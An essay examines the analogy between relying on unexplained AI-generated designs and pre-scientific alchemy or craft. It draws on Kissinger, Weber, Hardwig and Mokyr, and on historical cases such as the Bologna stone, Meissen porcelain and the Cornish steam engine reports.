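# The alchemy analogy: relying on AI technology that nobody can explain

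## What it means to rely on a design nobody can explain

The alchemy analogy recurs in writing about artificial intelligence (AI). Writers who use it say that if people come to depend on designs and answers from AI systems, and nobody can explain why those designs work, technology will be back where it stood before modern science. They compare this to alchemy, the pre-modern study and practice of transforming substances, to craft, in which people make things by recipes learned through practice and trial, or, in some cases, to magic.

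The analogy rests on a difference between two kinds of knowledge. Recipe knowledge is knowing what to do to get a result, such as how much sand and ash to use to make glass, and how hot and how long to heat them. Theory is knowledge of the regularities that explain why the recipe works. A person can have either without the other. An opaque design is one that works although nobody can explain why, so its users have the recipe but not the theory. It might be a drug or an antenna that a machine found last week, or a glaze that a potter found by accident a thousand years ago.

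An opaque design is also different from an opaque designer, though much of the writing on this subject confuses the two. Nobody can fully trace how a large neural network arrives at its output, because the output depends on billions of numbers adjusted during training. Yet that output may be a roof truss that any structural engineer can analyse by hand. Conversely, a programmer may understand every line of a short search program but not the circuit it returns.

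### The claim and the people who have made it

An engineer with a theory of bridges can predict how a new bridge will behave before anyone drives across it. She knows roughly what load will break it, and when it sags she can work out which part to change. Without the theory, she would have to learn all of this by trial and error.

If AI systems produce better designs than people can, but without reasons people can follow, firms and governments will use them anyway, because otherwise they would lose to rivals who do. They will have to rely on each design's test record and on trust in the machine that produced it. As these designs accumulate, society takes on what the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain calls intellectual debt. Engineers build some of the designs into others, and eventually people run a whole civilisation by following recipes they can't explain. In one respect they are worse off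 than the alchemist, because he could work out or alter his own recipes, while they depend on a machine for new ones.

The best-known version comes from Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state. In *How the Enlightenment Ends*, a June 2018 essay for The Atlantic, he described hearing a conference talk about a program that would soon challenge champions of the board game Go, which left him worried about how self-teaching machines would affect history. He feared that AI would produce unintended results, change how people think and what they value, and reach its goals without being able to explain its conclusions. The last concern is an early form of the alchemy claim. Kissinger asked what would become of human consciousness if AI surpassed its explanatory power and societies could no longer interpret their world in terms that were meaningful to them. He argued that the Enlightenment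 began with philosophical insights that a new technology, the printing press, then spread, whereas AI is a powerful technology that has arrived without a philosophy. In his reply, *What Begins After the End of the Enlightenment?* (2019), the philosopher Yuk Hui took Kissinger to mean that a technology rooted in Enlightenment thought was overtaking the philosophy it was based on.

Kissinger returned to the theme in *The Age of AI* (2021), written with the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the computer scientist Daniel Huttenlocher. It gives the examples of a chess program that played moves no grandmaster had conceived and an antibiotic that an AI found by analysing molecular properties human scientists did not understand. In a review, the political scientist Joseph Nye (2021) summed up the book's warning that AI challenges the primacy human reason has had since the Enlightenment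 began.

The same three men put the point most sharply in *ChatGPT Heralds an Intellectual Revolution*, a February 2023 essay for The Wall Street Journal. Enlightenment science, they wrote, advanced in steps that people could test and teach, whereas AI starts with the result. It therefore "furthers human knowledge but not human understanding". They expected its fluency to encourage unquestioning acceptance and a "magical atmosphere", and thought that an apparently all-knowing instrument might revive mystical religion. They also granted that AI together with human reason could be a more powerful means of discovery than human reason alone. This is a large concession, and people who quote the essay for its pessimism tend to leave it out.

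Kissinger's last book, *Genesis*, written with Schmidt and the technology consultant Craig Mundie, came out in 2024, after his death. *Genesis* warns that AI whose conclusions people cannot understand may bring "a return to a premodern acceptance of unexplained authority". Publishers Weekly's review (2024) quoted that line, then complained that the book had very little evidence and a great deal of speculation.

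The complaint fits the earlier essays too. Kissinger said he lacked technical competence in the field, and his main examples in 2018 were games and a chatbot, though nobody's safety depends on a Go move. He also combined a cultural prediction, that people will start to defer to machines as they once deferred to priests, with a technological one, that things people cannot explain will fail in ways they cannot foresee or will stop getting better. Kissinger cared mostly about the first, but the second is easier to check against cases. Critics inside the field have come closer to it, among them the machine-learning researcher Ali Rahimi, who compared his own discipline to alchemy in a 2017 talk.

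### Clarke's law and Weber's streetcar

References to magic in this debate usually draw on the third law of Arthur C. Clarke, the British science fiction writer: "Any sufficiently advanced technology is indistinguishable from magic." The law was not in the 1962 first edition of his book *Profiles of the Future*. According to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Clarke's Laws* (2016), it first appeared in a letter in *Science* on 19 January 1968, headed "Clarke's Third Law on UFO's", and Clarke added it to the book in the 1973 revision. The quotation scholar Fred Shapiro pointed to the same letter in *Clarke's Laws (UNCLASSIFIED)* (2009), a posting to a mailing list on American English.

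Whether a technology is indistinguishable from magic, in the law's terms, depends on who is looking at it. A mobile phone would look like magic to a medieval monk, but its designers see a set of parts with known jobs. The heading of the 1968 letter suggests that Clarke was thinking of this kind of gap, since an alien craft would astonish the people on the ground but presumably not its crew. Magic in Clarke's sense is therefore how a technology appears to people who cannot trace how it produces its effect, whether or not anybody else can. If an AI's design seems magical to its users, that is not evidence that the design has no explanation.

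The German sociologist Max Weber had gone further half a century earlier in *Science as a Vocation* (1919), first given as a lecture to students in Munich and usually dated to November 1917. He told them that we hardly know more about the conditions we live under than people in tribal societies know about theirs. Someone who rides a streetcar has no idea what sets it in motion, unless he is a physicist. He doesn't need to know, and he counts on the car to behave as it did yesterday. The "savage", as the translation calls him, knows incomparably more about his tools. Weber added a second example, which people quote less. He bet that almost every economist in the hall would give a different answer if asked why money sometimes buys more and sometimes less.

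The passenger differs in having "the knowledge or belief that if one but wished one could learn it", not in how much he actually knows. He assumes that no mysterious, incalculable forces are at work in the motor, so he feels no urge to placate it with spells. Weber called this the disenchantment of the world.

The words "or belief" matter because the passenger never tests his confidence. He could be right or wrong about what he would find if he asked, and there are three quite different possibilities.

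When a user can't explain a design, someone else may be able to. A streetcar passenger may not know how the motor works, but the engineers who built it can explain it, and he could follow their explanation after some months of study, so his confidence is sound.

It may be that *nobody knows yet*. Weber's example of the economists is close to this. The passenger can ask the experts, but they will give him several incompatible answers because the matter is unsettled. His belief that he could learn it at any time is false today, but research may make it true later.

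Or perhaps *nobody could know* why the thing works. A true account might have so many interacting parts that it can't be shortened and no human mind can hold all of it. In that case the passenger's belief is permanently false, and the disenchantment Weber described no longer holds for that object.

Weber equated the absence of mystery with being able, in principle, to master all things by calculation. In 1917, calculating and understanding went together, at least in the sort of example he had in mind. A neural network consists entirely of calculations, yet someone can carry them out without understanding the result. Anyone with the file and enough time could work through every multiplication by hand and get the same output as the machine, without learning why that output was a good one.

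People who lack an explanation for something find it very hard to tell whether nobody knows it yet or nobody could know it, because either way they see only a series of failed attempts. More failures make the pessimistic reading a little more likely, but establishing it would take an argument, about the limits of human understanding or about the object, that rules an explanation out. Kissinger and his co-authors offer no such argument, which is the weakest point of their essay in The Wall Street Journal. They write that the process by which a language model stores and retrieves what it has learned is unknown, and they leave open whether anyone will ever discover it, so they describe only something nobody knows yet. But their fears about a third way of knowing that is neither reason nor faith, and about obedience to an authority whose reasoning is out of reach, depend on the process being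 something nobody could know.

### Trusting experts

When they first hear the alchemy analogy, many people reply that everyone already relies on things they can't explain. Hardly any patients can explain how their antibiotics work, or passengers how a wing keeps a plane in the air. Since people routinely trust what others tell them, they ask what would be new about trusting a machine's output.

The standard statement of this idea is the philosopher John Hardwig's 1985 paper "Epistemic Dependence". Suppose an expert has good reasons for believing something, and a layman has good reasons for thinking that the expert has them. Hardwig argued that the layman then has good reasons for believing it too, even if he could never follow the expert's evidence. Hardwig accepted the uncomfortable consequence that the rational thing is sometimes not to think for oneself. Experts are in this position too.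 Hardwig gave the example of particle physics, where an experiment can need so many people with such different skills that no single author can vouch for the whole paper.

This argument answers the complaint that users of AI do not understand what they use. Weber had conceded that streetcar passengers do not understand the streetcar, and nobody thought that was a reason to give up streetcars. But the argument works only if Hardwig's chain of trust, however long, ends at a person or group who has the reasons. Suppose the passenger asks the driver why the brakes are safe, the driver asks the engineer, and the engineer replies that a program came up with the design and it has passed every test so far. Then nobody in the chain can explain why the brakes are safe.

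A defender of opaque designs can fairly reply that the tests give the engineer good reasons to believe that the brakes work. By Hardwig's argument, people further down the chain can reasonably share this narrower belief, since they can trust a tester as reasonably as a theorist. But the passenger no longer has much reason to expect the brakes to hold in conditions that the tests left out, such as a colder winter or a heavier car. An engineer with a theory could have worked out in advance whether they would hold, while one who has only the test record has to assume that the new conditions are similar enough to the old.

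The machine itself could perhaps count as the expert at the end of the chain, if someone has good reasons to think that it has good reasons. But if no person can follow those reasons, the case for trusting them rests on the machine's track record, which is just more testing. When nobody knows yet why a design works, or nobody could know, the case for relying on it depends on how much testing can show without theory. Hardwig's paper does not discuss that.

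### Mokyr on recipes without theory

The economic historian Joel Mokyr, of Northwestern University, has done much to answer this question for the past. He received half of the 2025 Nobel prize in economics for explaining how science and practical invention came to reinforce each other and keep economies growing. He uses the term "prescriptive knowledge" for recipe knowledge, meaning instructions, drawings and procedures. He uses "propositional knowledge" for theory, which he defines broadly to include any systematic description of natural regularities, with or without equations.

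In *The Gifts of Athena* (2002), Mokyr added a third term, the epistemic base of a technique, for the theory that supports it. A modern airliner has a wide base, because its designers can draw on aerodynamics, metallurgy and much else. The base is narrowest when all anyone knows about a technique is that it works. The alchemy claim is that AI will fill the world with techniques of this narrowest kind.

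Mokyr thinks narrow bases held earlier economies back. *From stagnation to sustained growth* (2025), the Nobel Prize's popular background to the award, gives figures for income per person in Sweden and England between 1300 and 1700. Incomes rose and fell but barely grew over those four centuries, even though Europeans had heavy ploughs, windmills and, later, the printing press. After the early nineteenth century, growth of a little under two per cent a year became normal in many industrial countries, which is enough to double a person's income over a working life. People had been inventing things all along, but now their inventions kept improving.

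His explanation is roughly that people who have only a recipe can improve it only by varying it and seeing what happens. Once they have tried the easy variations, they face an enormous number of other possible changes, most of them useless, and can't tell which are worth trying. They therefore put years into projects that the right theory would have shown to be hopeless. The Nobel committee's examples are the perpetual motion machine and the alchemist's attempt to make gold. When circumstances change, as with a different ore or a new fuel, the trials have to begin again. Mathematicians and natural philosophers did have theory before the Industrial Revolution, but they developed it without reference to what went on in workshops, so it was of little help there.

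That changed in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, as scientists began to insist on exact measurement, controlled experiments and results that others could reproduce. Theorists then worked to explain what practitioners had found, and practitioners used those theories to look for improvements. Steelmaking improved, for instance, once people understood that oxygen reduces the carbon in molten pig iron. Theory also helps to persuade people. Ignaz Semmelweis, a nineteenth-century Hungarian physician, saw that far fewer mothers died when doctors washed their hands, but he could not explain why. The committee thinks his ideas might have been accepted sooner if he had been able to show people the bacteria.

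This supports a modest version of the alchemy claim. Techniques without theory can be excellent, and people did go on refining them, but on Mokyr's account the refinements came slowly and then ran out. The growth figures don't justify a stronger claim. Mokyr holds that growth also needed skilled artisans who could turn a drawing into a working machine, and a society whose established interests could not block what threatened them. All of these changed in Britain within a few generations of one another, so national income figures cannot show how much of the growth was due to theory.

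The committee also wrote, in its Nobel Prize background for the general public, that Mokyr's work shows AI could strengthen the feedback between the two kinds of knowledge and speed up the accumulation of both. This is a single sentence with no argument attached, so it would be unwise to treat it as a finding. Still, it is striking that the committee found hope for AI in the theory that best explains why recipe-bound technology stalled. Kissinger and the committee are imagining different uses of AI. Mokyr's account predicts trouble if people stop at the recipes AI systems give them, and the reverse if people try to explain each unexplained success or the systems help explain it.

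The account is also difficult to apply to designs found by computer. Narrow bases were so crippling partly because blind trial was slow and expensive. A glassmaker could manage perhaps a few hundred batches in a year, whereas a program can test millions of candidate designs in an afternoon, at least where a simulation can replace physical trials. Techniques may have stalled because they lacked theory, or because trials were slow and expensive and theory was the only remedy anyone had. The historical record before computers gives little basis for separating these two explanations, which have very different implications for opaque designs.

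### Five questions

General argument does not go much further than this, so the next step is to look at cases. Nine cover the subject reasonably well. Three are historical: the alchemists and craftsmen, the steam engine, and medicines that doctors used without knowing how they worked. The other six are machine learning as a discipline, the habits of people who write prompts for chatbots, circuits designed by programs, game-playing programs, machine-written proofs, and the designs that a future AI might offer to people unable to check them. The same five questions apply to each case.

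1. **Who understood what?** Users, makers and theorists may each have known different things, and the answer shows whether someone else knew, nobody knew yet, or nobody could have known.
2. **How did people check it?** They may have used long experience, a controlled trial, a simulation, a measurement or a formal proof, and these differ enormously in what they can rule out.
3. **What happened outside the tested conditions?** Here a test record without a theory should be at its weakest, if the alchemy claim is right.
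4. **Could anyone repair or improve it?** Mokyr's account implies that people with only a recipe will manage small adjustments and then get stuck.
5. **What did a theory add when one came?** In some cases it came decades or centuries late, and the technique can then be compared with itself, before and after. Where no theory has come, the question is what people are having to do without.

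## What alchemists and craftsmen knew

Alchemists had plenty of theory. Much of it was wrong, but it guided what they tried, and the better alchemists tested it at the furnace. Historians have learned this in recent decades by reading alchemists' private papers and repeating some of their experiments. People who compare AI designs to alchemy usually assume that alchemists followed recipes they did not understand. Before then, few historians could have corrected that assumption, because *Isis*, a leading journal in the history of science, did not accept articles on alchemy, according to Inside Science.

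William Newman and Lawrence Principe have done much of this work. They and many of their colleagues use an old spelling, "chymistry", for everything from making gold to preparing medicines, because alchemy and chemistry became separate fields only in the eighteenth century, as the magazine Distillations explained in an article on Principe's work.

### Starkey's notebooks

In *Alchemy Tried in the Fire* (2002), Newman and Principe studied the laboratory notebooks that the American alchemist George Starkey kept in the 1650s. Starkey moved to London in 1650 and taught the young Robert Boyle, who is often called the father of chemistry.

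According to a review of the book in American Scientist (2003), Starkey worked in a way that a modern chemist would recognise. He read earlier authors, made a conjecture, ran experiments and drew a conclusion. When he believed that God had revealed a process to him, he tried that in the laboratory too, and it did not always work.

He also learned from the writings of the Belgian chymist Joan Baptista Van Helmont, who held that weight is always conserved. If that is true, the products of a reaction should weigh as much as the ingredients, and when they don't, something has escaped or got in. Newman and Principe traced this method of weighing from Van Helmont to Starkey and then to Wilhelm Homberg, a chymist at the Academy of Sciences in Paris. They suggested that Antoine Lavoisier, the French chemist who usually gets the credit for it, took it from Homberg. This counts against the analogy,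 because careful weighing is one of the things people most often say alchemy lacked.

Starkey wrote plainly in his notebooks, but in print he used allegories and left out steps and ingredients. According to Exeter Cathedral's *Searching for Nature's Secrets*, readers of his *Pyrotechny* had to decode symbols.

Starkey was probably more careful than most alchemists. Boyle complained that they often failed to test their products properly, so they could mistake a yellow product for gold. Even with his good habits, Starkey still believed that one metal could be turned into another.

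### The Bologna Stone

The most instructive case is a glowing stone that chymists all over Europe wanted but hardly any could make. Principe (2016) traced its history in *Chymical Exotica in the Seventeenth Century* and then made the stone himself.

Around 1603 Vincenzo Casciarolo, a shoemaker in Bologna who dabbled in alchemy, found heavy, glittering stones in the hills south of the city. He heated them, hoping to get precious metal. He got none, but the heated stones glowed in the dark after exposure to light. Galileo, who received a sample, later ranked them among the greatest marvels of nature. In 1622 Pierre Potier, a French physician living in Bologna, published two ways of preparing the stones. One was to powder the stone and heat it strongly in a crucible. The other was to shape the powder into small cakes with water or egg white, dry them, and burn them for five hours.

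Later authors copied these recipes repeatedly, but almost nobody outside Bologna could get them to work. The English naturalist John Ray got instructions in person from a Bologna chymist and still failed. Christian Mentzel, a German physician, watched an expert heat whole stones, then burned a lot of charcoal without making one glow, though he did a little better with cakes. In 1666 the *Philosophical Transactions*, the journal of the Royal Society in London, published a lament that the secret had been lost when a churchman died without passing it on.

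Homberg learned to make the stones in Italy and succeeded more than a hundred times. Then he tried it in Paris, with stones he had brought from Italy, and failed ten times in a row. A friend to whom he had promised a demonstration took him home and showed him a furnace built to Homberg's own design. There Homberg produced the brightest stones he had ever seen. His method was to roll each stone in powder made from other Bologna stones before heating it. The only difference he could find was that he had ground the powder in a bronze mortar at his friend's house and in an iron one in his own laboratory.

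He then ground separate batches in mortars of marble, porphyry, iron, bronze and lead, and crushed others on silver and tin plates and in a copper bowl. Only the powders from the bronze mortar and the copper bowl worked. When he ground every batch again in bronze, all of them worked except the one that had started in the iron mortar. The stones needed a trace of copper, the main ingredient of bronze, and a trace of iron stopped them from glowing. Longer grinding in bronze added more copper, which weakened the glow and finally stopped it. Later chemists found that copper has to make up between about one part in 20,000 and one part in 5,000, and that as little as 0.005 per cent of iron can prevent the glow.

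Homberg proposed an explanation, but he admitted in a paper he read to the Academy in 1694 that he had no convincing reason why copper helped and iron did harm. He never published the paper, and chemists rediscovered both effects only at the end of the nineteenth century. The explanation came in the middle of the twentieth century, when physicists worked out how electrons behave in solids. Light frees electrons from the traces of copper in the stone, and the copper glows as electrons slowly return.

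Homberg met another condition without knowing it. Principe built a furnace to Homberg's measurements, but it shattered several times before he found a clay that could stand the heat. On his first firing, one stone out of five glowed. About 80 per cent did after he had practised and had switched brands and got pure oak charcoal, which burns hotter and longer. But when he followed Potier's recipe and burned small cakes in an open heap of charcoal, they never glowed, even though he kept all iron away from them. The same kind of cake did glow in Homberg's furnace.

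The air vents made the difference. They are so small that the charcoal burns incompletely and gives off carbon monoxide. At 800 to 900 °C this gas takes the oxygen out of the stone, which is barium sulphate, and leaves barium sulphide, the material that glows:

BaSO₄ + 4CO → BaS + 4CO₂

In an open fire the charcoal has plenty of air and burns to carbon dioxide instead. Nobody in the seventeenth century could have known this, but someone in or near Bologna had hit on a furnace that worked. The engraving that accompanied Homberg's recipe shows the vents much too large, so a reader who copied the picture rather than the measurements would probably have failed.

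Principe had met the same kind of trouble before. In *The Secrets of Alchemy* (2013) he described trying to make a golden glass from a recipe by the alchemical author Basil Valentine, who specified "Hungarian antimony". Principe got ugly grey lumps until he tried an ore from Eastern Europe, which turned out to contain one or two per cent quartz. When he remelted the failures with a pinch of powdered quartz, they turned to golden glass too. Valentine had specified the right ore, but his readers could not tell whether that detail mattered or was just a habit of his.

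Homberg's case is strong evidence for one part of the alchemy claim. More than a hundred successes had not shown him that an iron mortar would spoil the process, because he had never used one. The case is weaker evidence that people without a theory are helpless when something goes wrong. Homberg found and fixed the fault by changing one thing at a time, some 250 years before anyone could explain it. But he also needed luck, because without the visit to his friend's house he would have had ten failures and nothing nearby to compare them with.

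A correct theory was not enough either. Modern chemists, who know the reaction, have tended to assume that the old chymists mixed the powdered stone with charcoal. Principe found no seventeenth-century text that describes this, and when he tried it, the resulting cakes never glowed.

### Porcelain at Meissen

European potters tried for centuries to copy Chinese porcelain, and the first to make the hard kind worked in Saxony. American Scientist's *Meissen Chymistry* attributes their success to local deposits of kaolin, a pure white clay, to kilns that could get hot enough, and to the people involved. The two best known are Ehrenfried Walther von Tschirnhaus, a mathematician and nobleman, and Johann Friedrich Böttger, a runaway apprentice pharmacist who claimed he could make gold.

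Heimann (2025), in *The German Polymath Ehrenfried Walther von Tschirnhaus*, gives most of the credit to the mathematician. In the 1690s Tschirnhaus used huge glass lenses to focus sunlight on minerals and see which would melt. In 1697 he published a general rule that two materials which hardly melt on their own, such as flint and chalk, may melt easily when mixed in the right proportions. He could not melt white clay from Colditz, in Saxony, even with his lenses, but with a little alabaster, limestone or chalk it became hard and translucent. He had no theory of why this happened, but he knew from his rule what to add to the clay and that the proportions were worth varying.

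Böttger arrived in 1701, when Augustus the Strong, the Elector of Saxony, had him kidnapped and ordered him to make gold. He made none, and his furnaces were so hot that his crucibles cracked. In May 1706 he met Tschirnhaus and a mining official, Gottfried Pabst von Ohain, and they developed a tougher mixture of clays for crucibles. The mixture turned out to make a handsome red stoneware that people would buy.

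The white porcelain came two years later. On 15 January 1708 somebody in the group wrote down seven mixtures and what became of them. The blog post *album et pellucidatum* (2015) gives the results after five hours in the kiln:

| Sample | Clay to alabaster | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | clay only | white |
| 2 | 4:1 | collapsed |
| 3 | 5:1 | collapsed |
| 4 | 6:1 | kept its shape, discoloured |
| 5 | 7:1 | success |
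| 6 | 8:1 | success |
| 7 | 9:1 | success |

The sheet describes the successful samples in rough Latin as white and translucent. Heimann counts the fourth sample among them, but the proportions he gives, 10 to 12.5 per cent alabaster, fit only the last three.

In July 1708 a load of nearly pure kaolin arrived from the Ore Mountains. According to Heimann, Tschirnhaus made and fired a cup that summer. Pabst von Ohain later recorded the recipe as nine parts Colditz clay, nine parts kaolin and three parts alabaster. Tschirnhaus died in October. The following March Böttger told the Elector that he could make porcelain, and the factory at Meissen opened in 1710.

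Historians have argued for two centuries about who deserves the credit. Deutsche Welle's *European Porcelain Celebrates 300 Years* attributes the January sheet to Böttger, while Heimann cites a handwriting analysis that points to Johann Jacob Bartholomäi, a physician in the group. Zumbulyadis (2010), in *Bottger's eureka!*, treats porcelain as the work of Böttger, Tschirnhaus and their circle of assistants and kiln builders. Who led the work affects how much of it was blind trial. If Tschirnhaus was in charge, the January test looks like an application of his rule. In any case, someone chose seven mixtures that differed only in the share of one ingredient, so the test was far from blind.

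The factory went on improving the porcelain without much theory. Pots made with alabaster tended to crack, so the factory switched to limestone from 1710, and from about 1720 to a rich feldspar rock close to what Chinese potters used. The modern explanation for the cracks is that alabaster gives off gas above 1,000 °C, when the clay has become too dense to let it out, whereas limestone has finished giving off its gas by about 850 °C. The factory could change the recipe without knowing this because cracked pots are easy to see.

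Secrecy did more damage. Meissen guarded its recipe for white porcelain, but secrets leaked, and rival works opened in Vienna in 1718 and Venice in 1720. The exact recipe for the red stoneware was lost until the chemist William Funk recovered it by experiment in 1919.

### Craft, alchemy and magic

The alchemy analogy runs together three ways of lacking an explanation. They differ in what people believed about the cause of their success.

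Craftspeople have recipes and little theory. A kiln worker at Meissen could mix nine parts of clay with one of alabaster without having a view on the nature of matter.

Alchemists held opinions, and they often wrote in code. A 2013 Bookforum review of Principe's book quotes his conclusion that their cryptic texts and pictures "encode real chemical processes that their authors carried out". Their mistakes could be reasonable. In 1705 Homberg argued that sulphur, which he took to be the active ingredient in all chemical change, was light lodged in matter. When Principe made his Bologna stones, he noticed that they stank of sulphur, and that the worse a stone smelled, the brighter it glowed. He thinks Homberg must have noticed this too. Presumably both smell and glow depended on how much barium sulphide had formed, so Homberg drew the wrong conclusion from a sound observation.

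People who believe in magic credit an effect to hidden powers, or to a person who commands them. In the late sixteenth century, the Medici rulers of Florence had experimenters working on imitation porcelain. The essay *The American Arcanum Porcelain and the Alchemical Tradition* quotes the historian William Eamon's view that a court would have taken success in making it as proof that nature's occult forces existed for the prince's "use and delight". Such a belief is about what causes an effect, whereas magic in Clarke's sense is only about how something appears.

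The same porcelain cup could be craft to the man who fired it, alchemy to Böttger and magic to a prince. Similarly, using an opaque AI design is closest to craft when its users claim only that it works. It is closer to alchemy when they make up a wrong explanation and rely on it, and it is magic when they decide that the machine has a wisdom nobody should question, which is roughly what Kissinger feared.

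### What changed with chemistry

In 1679 Homberg traded the secret of a barometer for the recipe for white phosphorus, a new substance that glowed and caught fire easily. He then gave Boyle the recipe in return for a secret about making gold. Knowledge traded this way reaches few people, and mistakes in it can last a long time. During the eighteenth century chemists increasingly published their methods and expected others to repeat them.

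They also agreed on names. In 1787 Lavoisier and three colleagues proposed naming substances by what they contained, so that "oil of vitriol" became sulphuric acid. They used measurements to decide between theories. Many chemists thought that burning things gave off a substance they called phlogiston, yet metals gained weight when they burned. In 1774 Lavoisier heated tin in a sealed flask and found that the total weight stayed the same. When he opened the flask, air rushed in, and the extra weight roughly matched what the tin had gained, so the tin had taken something out of the air. Some defenders of phlogiston replied that it might have negative weight, but over the next two decades most chemists gave up the theory.

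The Bologna recipe was in print from 1622, but publication helped hardly anyone for most of the century. Readers also needed a way to say which conditions mattered. A chemist who can specify barium sulphate with no iron and one part of copper in 10,000 can explain in one line what Mentzel could not learn by watching an expert.

Much of this remains possible with an opaque AI design. A firm can publish the complete design file and every test result, a far more exact description than Homberg could give of a furnace. It may prefer secrecy, though, for the same commercial reasons as Meissen. Engineers already have names for the parts of a circuit or a roof truss, though not for most of the numbers inside a neural network. They can measure what the design does and vary one condition at a time, as Homberg did with his mortars.

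The users of an opaque design claim only that it will pass certain tests. They don't offer an explanation of why it works that a measurement could prove wrong. Lavoisier could refute phlogiston because its supporters had used it to explain how things burn.

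## The steam engine, which came before thermodynamics

The steam engine is the standard example of a technology that people built before they had a theory of it. Thomas Newcomen's engine was pumping water out of an English coal mine in 1712. Thermodynamics, the science of heat and work, began with the French engineer Sadi Carnot in 1824, and the German physicist Rudolf Clausius gave it roughly its modern form in 1850. By then steam engines were draining mines, driving mills and pulling trains. The researcher Yann LeCun and others cite this history to argue that we can rely on AI for a while without being able to explain it, but it supports their view less clearly than they suggest.

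### From Newcomen to Clausius

Newcomen, an ironmonger from Devon, used steam mainly to make a vacuum. Steam at roughly atmospheric pressure filled a cylinder below a piston, and a spray of cold water condensed it. The air outside then pushed the piston down. The piston pulled down one end of a rocking beam, and the other end lifted the pump rods. But the spray also chilled the cylinder, and much of the next charge of steam went into reheating it. In 1769 James Watt, a Scottish instrument maker, patented a method of condensing the steam in a separate vessel so that the cylinder could stay hot.

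Engineers rated a pumping engine by its "duty", the number of pounds of water it could raise one foot on a bushel of coal. A Cornish bushel of coal weighed 94 pounds. That much good coal holds enough heat for about a billion foot-pounds of work, so a duty of ten million corresponds to an efficiency of about one per cent.

| Engine | Duty (millions) | Approximate efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomen's design, as John Smeaton improved it | 7–10 | 0.7–1% |
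| Watt's engine, early version | 18 | 1.8% |
| Watt's engine, fully developed | 26 | 2.6% |
| Cornish engines, about 1840 | 90 | 9% |

The earliest Newcomen engines were probably about 0.5 per cent efficient. Engineers therefore made the steam engine well over ten times as efficient before Clausius published. Carnot contributed almost nothing to this improvement, because hardly any of them had read him.

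Carnot compared heat in an engine to water falling over a mill wheel. Heat did work by passing from something hot to something cold, and the amount of work depended on the difference in temperature. He still thought of heat as a fluid, called caloric, which an engine could not use up. In the 1840s the English physicist James Joule showed by experiment that work turns into heat at a fixed rate. Clausius combined the two ideas, concluding that an engine turns some of the heat into work and has to pass the rest on to something colder.

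### What Newcomen and Watt already knew

Newcomen's engine depended on facts about air that natural philosophers had established only in the previous century. In the 1640s Evangelista Torricelli made the first barometer and argued that the weight of the air held up the mercury. In the 1650s Otto von Guericke pumped the air out of two joined copper hemispheres, and teams of horses could not pull them apart. In 1690 Denis Papin described a small cylinder in which condensing steam let the air push a piston down. Historians disagree about how much of this reached Newcomen, but it is hard to see why anyone would build such an engine without some idea that air exerts pressure. In Mokyr's terms, the engine had a narrow epistemic base, because people knew why the piston moved but not how much work they could get from a ton of coal.

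The argument over Watt is about how much he owed to Joseph Black, a professor at Glasgow who discovered around 1761 that boiling water takes in a great deal of heat without getting hotter. Black called this latent heat. Watt worked at the same university, and in the winter of 1763–64 he was repairing its model of a Newcomen engine when he noticed how much steam it used. John Robison, a friend of both men, later credited Watt's invention of the separate condenser to Black's theory. Watt denied that latent heat had suggested it, though he said he had learned from Black how to reason and experiment.

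Historians have taken both sides. The physics partly supports Watt. Latent heat explains why a little steam can warm so much cooling water, but the waste he fixed came from reheating cold metal at every stroke. He could discover that by measuring how many cylinderfuls of steam the engine used. But someone who had never met Black might not have thought of heat as a quantity to measure and track.

### The Cornish performance tables

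The biggest gains came in Cornwall, where tin and copper mines flooded and coal had to come by sea from Wales. *Data for engineering design*, by the economic historian Alessandro Nuvolari, describes how the mine owners, to cut their fuel bills, paid from 1811 for a monthly publication compiled by Joel Lean, a respected mine engineer. *Lean's Engine Reporter* listed the duty and technical details of each pumping engine and described how its crew ran it. A counter in a locked box recorded the strokes, which made the figures hard to inflate.

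At the start the duty was around 20 million, since everyday engines fell short of Watt's best. The engineers raised it mainly by using steam at higher pressure and letting it expand. They admitted steam for only part of the stroke, then shut the valve and let the trapped steam push the piston the rest of the way. They could not calculate what this would save, because they thought of the engine as driven by pressure, not by heat. They used the tables to find out which engines were doing best, copied them and made small changes, so each engineer could learn from everyone's engines. The engines ran day and night, and a change to one part often strained another, so it could take long use to find out whether a change had helped.

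Nuvolari attributes this unusual openness to the way people did business in the county. Investors often held shares in several mines, so they gained when all the engines improved. Mines hired engineers job by job, and an engineer whose engines had a high published duty could expect more work. Cornwall accounted for over 9 per cent of British steam engine patents between 1698 and 1812, but less than 1 per cent between 1813 and 1852, when it had the best pumping engines in the country. When the engineer Arthur Woolf tried to charge royalties on a patented engine, most mine owners waited for the patent to expire in 1818. He did not patent the improved valve he invented in 1823.

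Duty climbed steeply until about 1846 and then began to level off, much as one would expect from Mokyr's account. It is uncertain how much of the climb came from the tables. Cornish engineers also had expensive coal as a reason to save fuel and high-pressure steam as a means of doing so, and evidence from one county cannot cleanly separate these causes.

Without a theory, the engineers also had trouble convincing outsiders. In 1838 G. H. Palmer used the caloric theory to calculate that no steam engine could exceed a duty of 44 million. The Cornish reports already showed far more, and the theory led him to reject these correct measurements. The next year Robert Armstrong, who defended the engines of Lancashire, called the Cornish figures "gross exaggerations". Most of Britain kept to Watt's low-pressure engine until at least the late 1840s. Cheap coal was surely one reason, but Nuvolari thinks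 the lack of an explanation was another.

### The wheel experiment

In 2019 Maxime Derex and three colleagues published an experiment in *Nature Human Behaviour* that tested whether people can improve a device without understanding it. The device was a wheel that rolled down a one-metre track and had a movable weight on each of its four spokes. Students in France took part in 14 chains of five people. Each student had five tries at making the wheel roll faster, then passed on the last two settings and their speeds to the next person in the chain.

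The wheel's speed depends on how far the weights are from the axle and how evenly they are placed. Weights close to the axle give the wheel a low moment of inertia, so it gathers speed more easily. Weights placed unevenly, so that the centre of mass begins high up and to one side, give it a better start. After their five tries, the students looked at ten pairs of wheels and predicted which wheel in each pair would be faster.

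The first students in the chains finished with wheels that averaged 123.6 metres an hour, or about 29 seconds for the track. The fifth students' wheels averaged 145.7, or about 25 seconds, and the best possible speed was about 154. But scores on the ten questions barely changed, from 4.60 for the first students to 4.47 for the fifth.

In another 14 chains, the students could also write down a theory for the next person. Their wheels got no faster than those in the other chains. Of the 56 students who inherited a theory, only six got one that covered both factors, and 18 got one that covered neither. Those who inherited a theory about one factor understood that factor better and the other worse, apparently because they tried only wheels that followed the theory.

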